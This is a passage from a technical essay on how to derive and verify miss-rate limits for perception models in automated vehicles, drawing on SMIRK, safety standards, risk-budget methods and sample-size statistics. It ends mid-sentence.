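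| Requirement | Crossing | SMIRK |
|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrians | Detect those on or near the crossing from 50 m away | Miss at most 7% within 50 m |
| Missed frames | Miss no object in more than 1 of 5 frames | In 99% of five-frame sequences, miss no pedestrian within 80 m more than once |
| Error in position | At most 50 cm | At most 50 cm within 80 m |
| False detections | No requirement | At most 1 per 1,000 images within 80 m |
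| Camera frames per second | 30 | 10 |

Gauerhof and colleagues estimate that a car travelling at 60 km/h needs around 50 metres to stop at the crossing. They assume comfortable braking on a damp road, which slows the car by about 20 km/h every second. By the usual formula, braking at that rate takes only 25 metres. A reaction time of 1.5 seconds would account for the other 25, so the estimate is plausible, though cautious for an automated system.

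The rule of one missed frame in five is a 20% limit. It allows some misses because the car's computer may be too slow to identify every object in every frame, and the software that receives the detections ignores changes lasting a single frame. This explains why the car can tolerate isolated misses, but not why the limit is one in five. The rule also doesn't specify how many frames the limit is measured over. Over 100 frames, a detector could miss 20 in a row and still comply. A car at 60 km/h would travel 11 metres in that time.

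SMIRK's version closes this gap by applying the limit to every five consecutive frames, so two misses in a row break the rule. But SMIRK's camera records 10 frames per second instead of 30. At SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h, the car moves almost 2 metres between frames, compared with about half a metre at 60 km/h and 30 frames per second. The limit stayed at one frame in five despite this much longer distance.

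SMIRK's other limits also come largely from earlier work. The team required 93% accuracy within 80 metres, a figure from a worked example in AMLAS, the University of York's guidance on safety arguments for machine learning. An earlier paper by Henriksson and colleagues inspired the limits on misses and false detections. The team checked the 93% threshold in a feasibility study and in system tests. Such checks can show that a figure is achievable and works in the chosen scenarios, but not how many collisions a 7% miss rate would cause on real roads.

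The limit on false detections is much stricter than the limit on misses, and SMIRK's hazard analysis helps explain why. A driver can still brake if the system misses a pedestrian, but has almost no chance to counteract the system braking hard for no reason. This reasoning assumes an attentive driver, so a robotaxi developer couldn't use it to justify the 7% limit on misses.

### What the test results show about the limits

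Gauerhof and colleagues could not test their frame rule because they lacked the software to evaluate it. For single images, they calculated a log-average miss rate, which averages the miss rate over a range of permitted false detections per image. It was 29% for pedestrians more than 50 pixels tall and 47% for those between 50 and 75 pixels. They also could not determine from their dataset whether the detector met the 50-metre requirement, since most of the pedestrians in it were very close to the car. They present the example as a way of deriving requirements and don't claim that their detector is safe.

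SMIRK has fuller results, although only from a simulator with clear daytime weather and at most one pedestrian in view. Its detector works with an anomaly filter that rejects images unlike the training data, in order to prevent braking for objects such as cones. On the data reserved for independent verification, the filter changed the results considerably:

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with filter |
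|---|---|---|---|
| Misses within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per 100 images within 80 m | 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses | 1% in the requirement, 3% in the test | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector could not meet the limit on false detections without the filter, but the filter multiplied misses within 50 metres by about eighteen. Even so, the miss rate stayed well below the 7% limit. Whether SMIRK meets the frame rule is less clear, because the written requirement allows 1% of sequences to fail, while the results table applies a limit of 3%. SMIRK fails on 2.3% of sequences, which is within the table's limit but above the one in the requirement.

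The published counts also include a slice that exceeds the 7% limit. The filter caused 2,762 additional misses, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them involved the only adult man in the verification data, a road worker. He appears in roughly 31,000 images within that distance, so the complete system missed him in about 8% of them. The filter's training images showed three adults in casual or business clothes, so it probably treated his work clothing as an anomaly.

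*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* names children as the most troublesome slice and shows that they pass, at 0.8% within 50 metres. It doesn't apply the 7% limit separately to road workers or to pedestrians partly cut off by the edge of the image. The detector missed the cut-off pedestrians in 16% of cases without the filter and 22% with it. Those figures come from only about 1,000 images, but this group matters because people who have just entered the camera's view are often about to step into the road.

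### What the standards require instead

ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 (an American safety standard for autonomous products) set no maximum miss rate for a slice, so a developer can't justify a 10% or 20% limit by citing them.

Under ISO 21448, the developer must identify hazards and their triggering conditions, decide what remaining risk is acceptable, and test against that criterion. The tests must cover known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones. If the remaining risk is too high, the developer must modify the function and repeat the process. ISO/PAS 8800 likewise leaves the safety argument to each project. UL 4600 calls for a safety case covering the whole product, with indicators that the company keeps monitoring after release.

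*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* notes that standards of this kind specify what a company must provide, but that gathering the evidence and arguing that it suffices "is up to the specific organization". AMLAS is more detailed and lists 34 items of evidence, from data requirements to integration tests, but the developer still chooses the thresholds.

Standards have good reason to omit a universal limit, which would be too strict for some systems and too lax for others. A 10% miss rate per frame may be harmless in a slow shuttle that tracks each person over many frames and also has lidar, but intolerable in a fast car with one camera. Without a universal limit, however, two companies can follow the same standard and accept very different miss rates, so an outsider has to read their reasoning to compare them. The defensible way to set a limit is to derive it from the accident risk the vehicle is allowed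 to pose.

### Tests that measure braking

Regulators and consumer organisations mostly avoid the problem by testing the complete car. In the United States, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127) will require automatic emergency braking on all new light vehicles. According to Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026) in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, cars will have to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph (100 km/h). They must also detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness, and brake automatically for them at up to 45 mph (72 km/h).

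The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued the rule in May 2024. Six months later it published an amendment, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), in the Federal Register. Among other changes, the amendment corrected an error in the test where a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstruction. Carmakers challenged the rule in court in January 2025, and the case was still on hold in April 2026.

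On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for large manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031 (*Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*). The proposal is open for comment, so the 2029 deadline still stands. Preliminary tests of 2025 models had shown that the systems struggled to avoid contact consistently at high speeds and in low light. NHTSA is also asking for data on false braking, the other side of the trade-off in SMIRK's requirements.

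A braking test measures whether the car stops in time, which is what matters to the pedestrian. It includes the tracker, the brakes and every sensor, and it makes the confidence threshold irrelevant. Darkness is a separate condition with its own requirement, so good results by day can't compensate for bad ones at night. But a test track offers only a few dummies, speeds and lighting conditions, so a car that passes may still perform poorly on a slice the test doesn't include.

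UN Regulation 152, which applies in Europe and many other countries, also tests braking for a pedestrian dummy, but in daylight. It allows a car to fail up to 10% of its pedestrian test runs. This is a share of whole braking attempts under fixed conditions, so it does not justify a limit of a 10% miss rate per frame or a 10% drop in mAP. Euro NCAP, the European consumer rating programme, includes pedestrian tests at night and awards points for how well the car avoids or softens the impact.

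Such a test can miss failures that depend on what a pedestrian is wearing. In January 2025 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, reported night tests of three cars with a dummy in different outfits. Two of the cars hit the dummy in most runs, and often didn't slow down at all when it wore reflective clothing. Road workers wear reflective strips to help human drivers recognise them. A standard dummy in ordinary clothes would not have exposed this weakness, just as SMIRK's overall miss rate did not reveal the trouble with its road worker.

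### Stating a distance instead of a percentage

A developer can also ask how far away the model detects an object reliably. Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Characteristics Distance*, propose a metric of that name. They score each detection by multiplying its IoU by its confidence, so a high score requires both a well-placed box and a confident model. The user chooses a minimum score and a minimum probability of exceeding it. The Perception Characteristics Distance (PCD) is the greatest distance at which the detector still meets both:

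PCD = max { x : P(score at distance x > minimum score) > minimum probability }

To estimate the probability, the group fits a smooth curve to the scores as a function of the object's distance. It then divides the distance range wherever the scatter around the curve changes, and assumes the scores within each section are normally distributed.

The spread of a detector's scores can matter more than their average. Suppose a detector counts as reliable if it has at least an 80% probability of scoring above 0.5. At 60 metres, its scores average 0.65 with a standard deviation of 0.10, so about 93% exceed 0.5. At 80 metres, the average is only slightly lower, at 0.60, but the standard deviation doubles to 0.20, so only 69% exceed 0.5 and the detector is no longer reliable.

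Jiang and colleagues recorded 1,231 images of a red car and a pedestrian dummy on a test road in Virginia, at distances from 4 to 250 metres. They varied only the light and the weather, which avoids the mixing of weather and location effects that occurs in comparisons across datasets. The artificial rain fell at 64 millimetres per hour. The distance at which the detector Grounding DINO reliably found the car was much shorter in daytime rain than on a clear day.

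Engineers can compare a detection range, unlike a percentage, directly with the stopping distance. If a detector is reliable up to 35 metres in rain at night, a car at 50 km/h can stop in time on a dry road, where it needs 21 metres, but not on a slippery one, where it needs 39. Engineers can also see from this comparison that driving more slowly would help, which they could not tell from a relative drop of 15%.

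A minimum probability of 80% still allows one detection in five to fall short. Jiang and colleagues recommend a lower threshold where the car may have to brake for vulnerable road users, because missing one has severe consequences. That makes sense for the minimum score, since a car should react even to an uncertain detection of a pedestrian. Lowering the minimum probability would have the opposite effect, because it would lengthen the stated distance by tolerating more failures.

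The definition can also hide a gap at close range. Because PCD is the greatest distance that meets the criterion, a detector that fails between 20 and 30 metres but meets it again at 40 gets a PCD of at least 40. For safety, it would be better to use the distance up to which the detector is reliable without interruption. One dummy can't represent children, wheelchair users or people half hidden by parked cars, so a developer would need a separate distance for each critical slice.

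### An alarm or a proof

A round figure is still useful for deciding when to investigate. A team might require someone to examine the missed objects before release whenever a new model loses more than 10% of its recall on a slice. The exact figure matters little, because crossing it leads only to an investigation. If the limit is too strict, the team wastes some time, and if it is too loose, the team discovers problems later. Setting the figure in advance also makes it harder to explain away a bad result when the release date is near.

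The right alarm depends on how often the detector misses pedestrians in clear conditions. If it misses 1%, an alarm set at a 10% relative drop in recall would go off only when misses had risen to almost 11%, which is far too late. An alarm set to go off when misses double would do so at 2%. If the detector already misses 45%, misses would not double until they reached 90%, so the drop in recall is the better signal. Slices with few objects will also set off some false alarms by chance.

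The same figure is much harder to defend as proof of safety. A team can meet a limit on misses by lowering the confidence threshold and accepting more false detections, or by widening the slice to include easier objects. It therefore has to fix the threshold, the slice and a limit on false detections before the test. SMIRK's developers did part of this by setting the confidence threshold at 0.448 on development data to meet the limit on false detections, then measuring the resulting misses. The miss limit still did not reveal the failure to detect the road worker, because it covered everyone within 50 metres as one group.

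Even a perfect detection result doesn't prove that the car will avoid a collision. In 25 simulated scenarios with a pedestrian, SMIRK detected the person in the first required frame and braked every time. The car still hit two of the pedestrians, who had started only 15 and 20 metres ahead of it.

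## How a slice limit follows from the risk a vehicle may pose

A developer can justify a slice limit by working backwards from a tolerable collision rate for the vehicle. The developer divides this rate among hazardous situations and works out how often the perception model may fail in each. The result is a limit on missed encounters, in which the car doesn't detect the road user in time. Converting it into a limit on missed frames is much harder.

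### From a collision budget to an encounter miss rate

Suppose a developer decides that perception errors may cause at most ten serious collisions per million hours of driving, and allots one of the ten to pedestrians at night. The car meets a pedestrian at night for whom it has to brake or steer 0.1 times per hour, or once every ten hours. Half of the misses end in a collision, because in the other half the pedestrian jumps back or the car passes just in front of them. The limit is then:

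allowed encounter miss rate = collision budget / (relevant encounters per hour × chance that a miss ends in a collision)

= 0.000001 / (0.1 × 0.5) = 0.00002

The car may miss 2 in 100,000 such pedestrians. The budget and the encounter rate must refer to the same hours, here all hours driven, day and night. Pedestrians who stay on the pavement don't count as relevant encounters, however badly the model detects them.

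The developer can split the limit further. If a tenth of these encounters happen in rain, miss rates of 10 in 100,000 in rain and 1.1 in 100,000 in dry weather still average about 2 in 100,000. A rare condition can therefore have a looser limit than a common one, although people who walk in the rain then bear more of the risk.

### How BMW budgets risk

Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe the method behind BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. They budget for injuries rather than collisions, which adds one factor:

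injury rate = scenario rate × chance of hazardous behaviour × chance of collision × chance of injury

In their main example, the car ahead steers around a vehicle that has stopped between two lanes, and the automated car must react to the obstacle. This happens once every 50 hours. A car that doesn't react always collides, and one collision in ten is fatal. If the scenario is allowed to cause at most one fatal accident per billion hours, the system can fail to react in at most 0.000000001 / (0.02 × 1 × 0.1) of cases, or 1 in 2 million. The group simplified its numbers for illustration, so they don't describe the real car.

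Some hazards need no detection requirement. Trees falling between the car and the vehicle ahead would cause about 0.6 severe injuries per billion hours even if the car never reacted, and the group accepts that risk. In another example, automatic lane changes would require a failure rate that seems unrealistically low for the planned sensors, so the developer drops the function.

For the blocked lane, the first simulation gave 1.1 severe or fatal injuries per million hours, compared with a human benchmark of 0.15 for all scenarios together. Most of the risk came from high speeds, where the car detected the obstacle later and needed longer to brake. To reduce the risk, the group limited how much faster the car may drive than the traffic in neighbouring lanes. The tolerable miss rate therefore depends on how the car drives as well as on the perception model. *PEM* (2023) likewise argues that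 no perception metric suits every driving policy, because different driving styles need different perception quality.

A detection can also be late rather than missed entirely. Werling and colleagues record the distance at which each sensor detects the obstacle, instead of a pass or fail, because even a late detection may reduce the impact speed. The braking effort that Kaul and colleagues calculate could serve a similar purpose.

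Multiplying average values can underestimate the risk when one condition affects several factors. Werling and colleagues give the example of rain, which shortens detection distances and lengthens braking distances. Suppose half of all encounters with pedestrians happen on wet roads. On dry roads the car misses 1 pedestrian in 100,000, and 20% of misses end in a collision. On wet roads it misses 9 in 100,000, and 80% of misses end in a collision. Multiplying the averages, 5 in 100,000 and 50%, gives 2.5 collisions per 100,000 encounters. Calculating the risk for each condition separately and then averaging gives the correct figure, 3.7.

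### Mean time between failures

*MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) applies the same reasoning to following another car on a motorway. MTBF stands for mean time between failures, which here means the average driving time between two collisions. In its simplest form, the model multiplies the rate of severe perception misses by the share of time in which such a miss would cause a collision.

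The group estimated that share from drone recordings of German motorways. In 19.9% of the driving time, the car ahead was braking, or was slower and less than five seconds from a collision with the car behind. As a human benchmark, the group used the 19,980 accidents with severe or fatal injuries on German motorways in 2019, or one per 130,000 hours of driving at an assumed average of 100 km/h.

Oboril and colleagues want automated cars to do 10 to 100 times better, with one such collision every 1 to 10 million hours. A target of 1 million hours allows one severe miss every 200,000 hours, and a target of 10 million allows one every 2 million.

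They then tested PointPillars, a lidar detector with a recall of around 90%. In 1.4 hours of recordings, it had three severe misses that lasted 17 frames in total. They counted each frame as a separate miss, which gives about 12 misses per hour and a collision roughly every 25 minutes. Counting three misses instead of 17 gives a collision every 2.3 hours.

Neither figure can be taken as a prediction for a real car, because the group assumed that every undetected vehicle was standing still and used the Lyft dataset for lack of a large public set of motorway recordings. Still, counting events instead of frames changes the result almost sixfold, and the group says the next step is to add the duration of errors to its model.

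### Splitting the budget over conditions and frames

Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, take the duration of errors into account. Their method divides the tolerable crash probability in four steps:

1. **Divide it among hazardous misperception patterns.** Each pattern pairs a driving scenario with a sequence of errors that would cause a crash in it, such as waiting to turn left and failing to detect an oncoming car for several frames. The patterns don't overlap, so their shares add up. A remainder covers scenarios that nobody foresaw.
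2. **Break down each share.** It is the product of how often the scenario occurs, how likely the error sequence is in it, and how likely the sequence is to end in a crash.
3. **Split the probability of the error sequence over perception conditions,** such as light or crowding. These affect what the model detects but not how the car moves.
4. **Link the sequence to single frames** with a formula that can differ between conditions.

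In their case study, a car approaches a stopped vehicle at up to 40 km/h, and PointPillars produces ten results per second. The tracker drops the stopped vehicle after nine missed frames in a row. In the worst case, the car then stops braking and accelerates, and after five more missed frames it can no longer avoid a crash. The hazardous pattern is therefore at least 14 missed frames out of a maximum of 55. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses the same scenario and frame counts.

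Salay and colleagues split the scenario into ordinary scenes and crowded ones, with more than ten objects within 40 metres. For each, they took the upper end of a 99% confidence interval for the miss rate per frame and calculated the chance of 14 or more misses, assuming independent frames:

| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Frames tested | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate per frame | 5.2% | 4.5% |
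| Upper bound on that rate | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Chance of 14 or more misses in 55 frames | 1.15 in 100,000 | 206 in 100,000 |
| Share of scenes (upper bound) | 97.3% | 4.3% |
| Contribution to the total | 1.1 in 100,000 | 8.9 in 100,000 |

Crowded scenes account for almost nine tenths of the total, although the detector missed slightly fewer cars in them. This is because the group had only 67 crowded frames, so the true miss rate could be much higher than the measured one. If the rate were exactly 4.5%, the chance of 14 misses would be about 1 in 10 million, roughly 20,000 times lower. When a crash requires many misses, modest uncertainty about the miss rate in single frames makes the probability of the whole sequence far more uncertain.

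The final bound on the crash probability is 2.2 in 10 million per frame. At 36,000 frames per hour, this allows a crash every 125 hours. The bound is deliberately pessimistic, since it assumes a stopped car at every intersection and a crash after every sequence with 14 misses. A developer would have to replace such assumptions with measurements before using the figure in a safety case.

However, the assumption that frames are independent is optimistic. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that a detector will probably keep missing an unusual car it has missed once, and that such cars need a different formula. They make a similar point about surfaces that reflect laser light poorly.

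### The same frame miss rate, very different encounters

Return to the limit of 2 missed night-time pedestrians in 100,000. Suppose the model misses 15% of frames in this slice, and the car records 12 frames of each pedestrian before it must brake. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing all 12 is:

0.15¹² ≈ 0.00000000013

This is about 1.3 in 10 billion, far below the limit. But the same 15% can also arise in other ways:

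| How the misses occur | Chance of missing all 12 frames | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Independently in every frame | 1.3 in 10 billion | About 150,000 times lower |
| One pedestrian in 1,000 is invisible to the model throughout, the rest of the misses are independent | 0.1% | 50 times higher |
| After a missed frame, the next is also a miss 80% of the time | 1.3% | About 640 times higher |
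| 15% of pedestrians are invisible throughout, the model always detects the others | 15% | 7,500 times higher |

A test that reports only the frame miss rate can't distinguish these four detectors. A stricter frame limit doesn't solve the problem, because a model that misses 1% of frames by never detecting 1% of pedestrians still exceeds the encounter limit by a factor of 500. The frame miss rate alone could guarantee that a detector meets the encounter limit only if it were no higher than 2 in 100,000, and no detector in the published tests comes close to that.

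In practice, a detector that misses an object in one frame tends to keep missing it in the next few. Motro and Ghosh (2019) argue in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* that detections in nearby frames are highly correlated because the object and its surroundings hardly change between them. In their example, a detector loses a car for three frames, probably because the car is distant and black and absorbs much of the laser light.

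Assuming that misses are independent can also make the tracker drop an object too soon. In that example, the tracker initially assigns a 99.9% probability to the car's existence. If it models misses as random, occurring in 5% of frames, three misses in a row lower that probability to 11%. Motro and Ghosh's tracker allows for an object to become temporarily undetectable, and its probability after the same three misses is 87.5%. This helps with a car that the detector has already found, but not with a pedestrian it never detects.

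The result also depends on what counts as a missed encounter. Counting only encounters in which the model misses all 12 frames is lenient, since a tracker usually needs several detections before the car reacts. If the tracker needs 6 detections out of 12, a model with independent misses in 15% of frames fails in 67 of 100,000 encounters, about 34 times the limit. The developer therefore has to state the tracker's rule along with the limit. Under *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (2023), testers specify whether a single missed frame within a track counts as an error, and may ignore one that is provably irrelevant if the test focuses on the driving task.

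### A worked derivation from aviation

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, uses this kind of tracker rule to derive a limit on missed images. The example is a system that warns pilots when their aircraft taxis towards an area marked by a no-entry sign. A neural network checks each camera image for the sign.

Aviation guidance associates a failure with minor consequences with a probability of at most 1 in 1,000 per flight hour. After dividing this among the system's components and allowing for two signs per flight, Pai arrives at 2 missed signs in 10,000. The system has 12 images in which to find the sign and warns the pilot if at least 6 contain a detection, in any order. It therefore fails if it misses 7 or more. With p as the miss rate per image and independent images, the requirement is:

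Σ C(12, *k*) · p^*k* · (1 − p)^(12−*k*) ≤ 0.0002, summed over *k* = 7 to 12

C(12, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* images from 12. The highest acceptable p is 12.4%. Pai sets the limit at 10%, and at that limit the system would miss about 5 signs in 100,000.

In Pai, the limit rises from roughly 9% to 18% as the number of detections the system requires falls from seven to five. Requiring fewer detections allows a weaker network but also makes false warnings easier to trigger, which the derivation doesn't account for. If the system may miss at most 2 night-time pedestrians in 100,000, a rule of 6 detections out of 12 allows a frame miss rate of about 8.7%. A limit near 10% can therefore follow from a safety target if the misses are independent.

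Pai acknowledges that they aren't. The images show the same scene moments apart, so the network tends to repeat its mistakes. Pai therefore says that developers may use the formula to set requirements but not to verify them, and that they must test the finished system on realistic image sequences.

That answer is only partly convincing. A network that misses 1% of the signs in every image meets the 10% limit per image, but it misses 50 times as many signs as the target of at most 2 in 10,000 allows. Pai also keeps that target as a separate requirement, which is what protects the aircraft. The 10% limit can therefore serve as a warning during development, but meeting it doesn't prove that the network is safe.

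Several other assumptions also fit an airport better than a road:

- **The object.** A no-entry sign has a standard design and stays where it is. Pedestrians differ in size, clothing and posture, and some of these differences persist throughout an encounter.
- **The time available.** Pai takes the 12 images from an earlier design with a taxiing speed of up to 30 knots and detection from 85 metres. With 3 seconds for the pilot to react and braking at 6 m/s², the aircraft needs about 66 metres to stop, which leaves a little over a second for detection. A pedestrian who steps out from behind a van 15 metres ahead may appear in far fewer than 12 frames before the car must brake.
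- **The consequences.** The pilot is the main safeguard and the system only adds a warning, so Pai can treat a missed sign as minor. As with SMIRK's limit on misses, this reasoning doesn't carry over to a robotaxi.

The procedure transfers well to other cases because it requires the developer to state the safety target, the number of frames and the tracker's rule. The 10% limit depends on all three, so it can't be carried over.

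### Which risk to tolerate

Each input to the calculation affects the slice limit directly, so a tenfold difference in tolerable risk produces a tenfold difference in the limit. Oboril and colleagues cite a German government ethics commission's position that automated driving must bring "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". BMW's framework turns this into a "positive risk balance", which requires the system to cause fewer injuries per hour than human drivers at each of three levels of severity, with an extra safety factor. Oboril and colleagues' target of 10 to 100 times better than human drivers is much stricter, but that range leaves the slice limit uncertain by a factor of ten.

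The human benchmark also changes with the ODD. If developers restrict a system to conditions in which people rarely have accidents, the system must be safer than people are in those conditions. A fixed criterion stays the same across ODDs. Werling and colleagues mention one called minimum endogenous mortality, which is based on a natural death rate of 2 in 10,000 per year. If a technical system may add a twentieth of that rate, the limit for a car used 400 hours a year is 25 deaths per billion hours. In their illustrative figures for traffic jams, human drivers cause 10 deaths per billion hours, so a system could meet the limit and still cause two and a half times as many deaths as human drivers over the same number of hours. The rule is also hard to apply to pedestrians, because they are exposed to many cars rather than one.

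Developers must also decide which collisions count against the budget. BMW's framework excludes collisions that are caused by other people's misconduct and that the system can't prevent. This is reasonable if a pedestrian steps out within the car's stopping distance. But if the car had room to stop and hit the pedestrian because its model failed to detect them, the collision should count, even if the pedestrian crossed at a red light.

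### How often the conditions occur

Exposure estimates can be as uncertain as the tolerable risk. If the cars in the first example move to a nightlife district and meet one relevant pedestrian per hour instead of 0.1, the limit falls from 2 in 100,000 to 2 in a million, even though the model and the collision budget are the same.

Salay and colleagues suggest using data from weather services to estimate how often weather conditions occur, and sales statistics to estimate how common car colours and shapes are, but warn that both vary by region. Werling and colleagues use data from customers' cars. Even large datasets may be too small. Oboril and colleagues found that the distribution of speeds in their 150 hours of drone recordings still changed considerably with each file they added. Those recordings also show human drivers, and an automated car that keeps a longer distance will get into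 dangerous situations at a different rate.

A developer can choose pessimistic values where data are missing. For the falling tree, Werling and colleagues knew of one case on German motorways in ten years and assumed one in five years. But several pessimistic assumptions multiply, and no system may be able to meet the resulting limit. The group therefore checks which assumptions contribute most to the estimated risk and uses better data to replace those first.

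The chance that a miss ends in a collision has to be estimated from simulations or simplified calculations. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) simulates a car whose driving policy is perfect once it has detected a hazard. Accidents were visibly more likely with a perception failure probability of 1 in 1,000 than with 1 in 10,000. A real driving policy also makes mistakes, so part of the budget has to cover them.

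### Averaging over groups of road users

A positive risk balance compares average injury rates, so it allows the risk to shift from one group to another. Suppose human drivers severely injure 80 car occupants and 20 pedestrians over a given number of driving hours, and an automated fleet severely injures 40 occupants and 30 pedestrians over the same number of hours. Total severe injuries fall from 100 to 70, but severe injuries to pedestrians rise by 50%.

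A very small group hardly affects the average. If one pedestrian in 100,000 uses an unusual type of wheelchair and the model never detects such users, these misses account for only half of the limit of 2 in 100,000.

The argument for averaging is that it can prevent more injuries overall, because developers can reduce risk wherever this is easiest. Werling and colleagues expect to move parts of the budget between scenarios during development for this reason. That seems acceptable when both scenarios affect the same people, such as two hazards to the occupants of a car on a motorway. It is much harder to defend when the risk moves from occupants, who chose to use the system and benefit from it, to pedestrians, who neither chose it nor benefit from it.

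A developer can keep the limit on total risk and add a maximum encounter miss rate for each group, such as children, wheelchair users and road workers. The simplest choice is to apply the same 2 in 100,000 to every group. The developer then needs enough recorded encounters with each group to show that the model meets the limit, and these recordings are hardest to obtain for the smallest groups.

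## How much data it takes to show that a slice meets its limit

Suppose a detector misses 8 of 100 pedestrians in a slice where the limit is a 10% miss rate. A detector that really misses 10% would do at least this well by chance in about a third of such tests. Showing that the true rate is below the limit takes more data than many slices contain, especially when many of the frames show the same few people.

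### The zero-failure bound

The test starts by assuming that the detector's true miss rate equals the limit, α. The developer calculates the chance that such a detector would do at least as well as the observed result. If that chance is no higher than a chosen error probability δ, usually 5%, the result counts as evidence that the true rate is below the limit. For 8 misses among 100 people, the calculation rules out only miss rates above about 14%. At the same measured rate, the developer would need about 650 people to rule out a true miss rate of 10% or more.

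The best possible result is no misses at all. A detector with a miss rate of α finds all of *n* independent people with probability (1 − α)^*n*. This probability must not exceed δ, so the smallest sufficient number is:

n ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − α)

A single miss raises the number by more than half:

| Limit on the miss rate | Cases needed with no misses | With one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 22 |
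| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 47,400 |

For the earlier limit of 2 missed encounters in 100,000, the developer needs about 150,000 relevant encounters without a miss. At one such encounter every ten hours, that means 1.5 million hours of driving.

ISO 21448 applies the same reasoning to whole vehicles. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), the standard's stopping rule at 95% confidence requires a vehicle to drive about three times the acceptable average distance between hazardous events without having one. If an event occurs, the test has failed, and the developer can't extend the drive to make up for it. Every further attempt is another chance to pass by luck. A detector that misses 10% of people has a 4.7% chance of finding all 29 people in a test of 29, but a 21% chance of doing so at least once in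 five attempts.

### Twenty-two trucks at night

In Mahin and colleagues' weather study, YOLO11m's average precision for trucks dropped 91% at night, but the night data included only 22 trucks. The detector found 5 of them, a recall of 23%, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of true values reasonably compatible with the result) of 8% to 45%. On clear days it found 59% of 2,205 trucks, with an interval of 57% to 61%. The gap between the intervals is wide enough to show a real difference in recall, if the trucks are independent cases.

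The size of the loss is much less certain. Recall fell by 61% in relative terms, but the interval for night recall is consistent with a fall of anywhere from 23% to 87%. The 91% refers to average precision, which also counts false detections. A precision of 13% with five correct boxes implies that the detector reported about 40 trucks, about 35 of them false, so the score depends heavily on how the five correct boxes ranked among the false ones. It supports concluding that the detector did much worse on these trucks, but a developer shouldn't use 91% as an estimate for night traffic in general.

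The interval for the miss rate is 55% to 92%, so the 22 trucks are enough to show that the detector exceeds a 20% limit. They could not have shown that it meets a 10% limit, because even if it had found all 22, miss rates of up to 12.7% would have remained possible.

Testing the other detectors doesn't enlarge the sample, because they were all tested on the same 22 trucks. Faster R-CNN found 9 of them and DETR found 8, and both intervals include the detector's recall on clear days. A truck that is unusually dark or distant may be hard for all five detectors, so their results can't be added up as if they covered 110 trucks.

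The interval also assumes that the trucks are a random sample of night traffic. *ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021), the paper that introduced the dataset, describes how the images were chosen by hand from several days of driving to make the scenes as complex and varied as possible. Images from one recording are at least 20 seconds or 50 metres apart, whichever comes first. At 50 km/h, a car covers 50 metres in under four seconds, so the same parked truck could appear in two images.

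### Why frames are not separate cases

The persistent errors described earlier can last many seconds. In one recording that Kaul and colleagues examined, BEVFusion missed a real vehicle in the car's own lane for about 16 seconds. At ten labelled frames per second, that one missed vehicle counts as about 160 missed frames. In another recording, AB3DMOT reported a nonexistent object about 20 metres ahead for 39 frames, or 19 seconds.

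Not every cause produces such long runs of errors. Salay and colleagues suggest that position errors caused by falling rain can be treated as independent of one another, unlike those caused by a poorly reflecting car.

A standard correction from survey statistics converts dependent frames into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here *n* is the total number of frames, *m* the number of frames per person and ρ the correlation between two frames of the same person. For 100 people with 20 frames each, the 2,000 frames are equivalent to 2,000 independent cases if ρ is 0, about 190 if ρ is 0.5, and 100 if ρ is 1. With a miss rate of 15%, the standard errors for these three values of ρ are 0.8, 2.6 and 3.6 percentage points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends a similar correction for language-model tests that ask several questions about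 one text.

People in the same recording share the street, the weather and the lighting. If a detector fails on a wet road lit by a particular kind of street lamp, it may miss everyone there. Unless a developer can show that misses within a recording are independent, it is safer to count each recording as one case, even when it shows several people.

### False alarms and false passes

Comparing measured miss rates directly with a limit can fail slices that meet it and pass slices that don't. Suppose a team tests 40 slices, each with 30 independent people, against a limit of 10%. If the true miss rate is 8% in every slice, about 9 slices will show four or more misses and fail. If the true rate is 15% in every slice, about 13 will show three or fewer and pass.

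A formal test limits the chance of a false pass in each slice, but the chance of at least one false pass grows with the number of slices. If all 40 slices have a true rate just above the limit, each still has up to a 5% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is then as high as 87%, if the tests are independent. When a safety argument relies on all the passes, testers can divide the 5% by the number of slices. Each slice then needs 64 people without a miss instead of 29.

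The correction adds only modestly to the data needed per slice because *n* grows with the logarithm of 1/δ. Each of the 720 combinations of conditions in the earlier example would need 91 people without a miss, for a total of 65,520. The number of slices therefore adds much more to the total than the correction does, so developers should select the critical slices before they start recording.

The correction also makes it harder for a good detector to pass. For slices used only as alarms, a team may prefer to accept some false alarms and retest on new recordings, because a failure due to chance would recur on the same recordings.

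### Borrowing evidence from related slices

A developer with too few cases can combine related slices, such as pedestrians in light and heavy rain. The simplest way is to merge them, but the merged average can hide a weak group. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, use a more careful method called shrinkage. It moves each group's estimate towards the value that the other groups suggest, and moves uncertain estimates further. The weight on the group's own result is:

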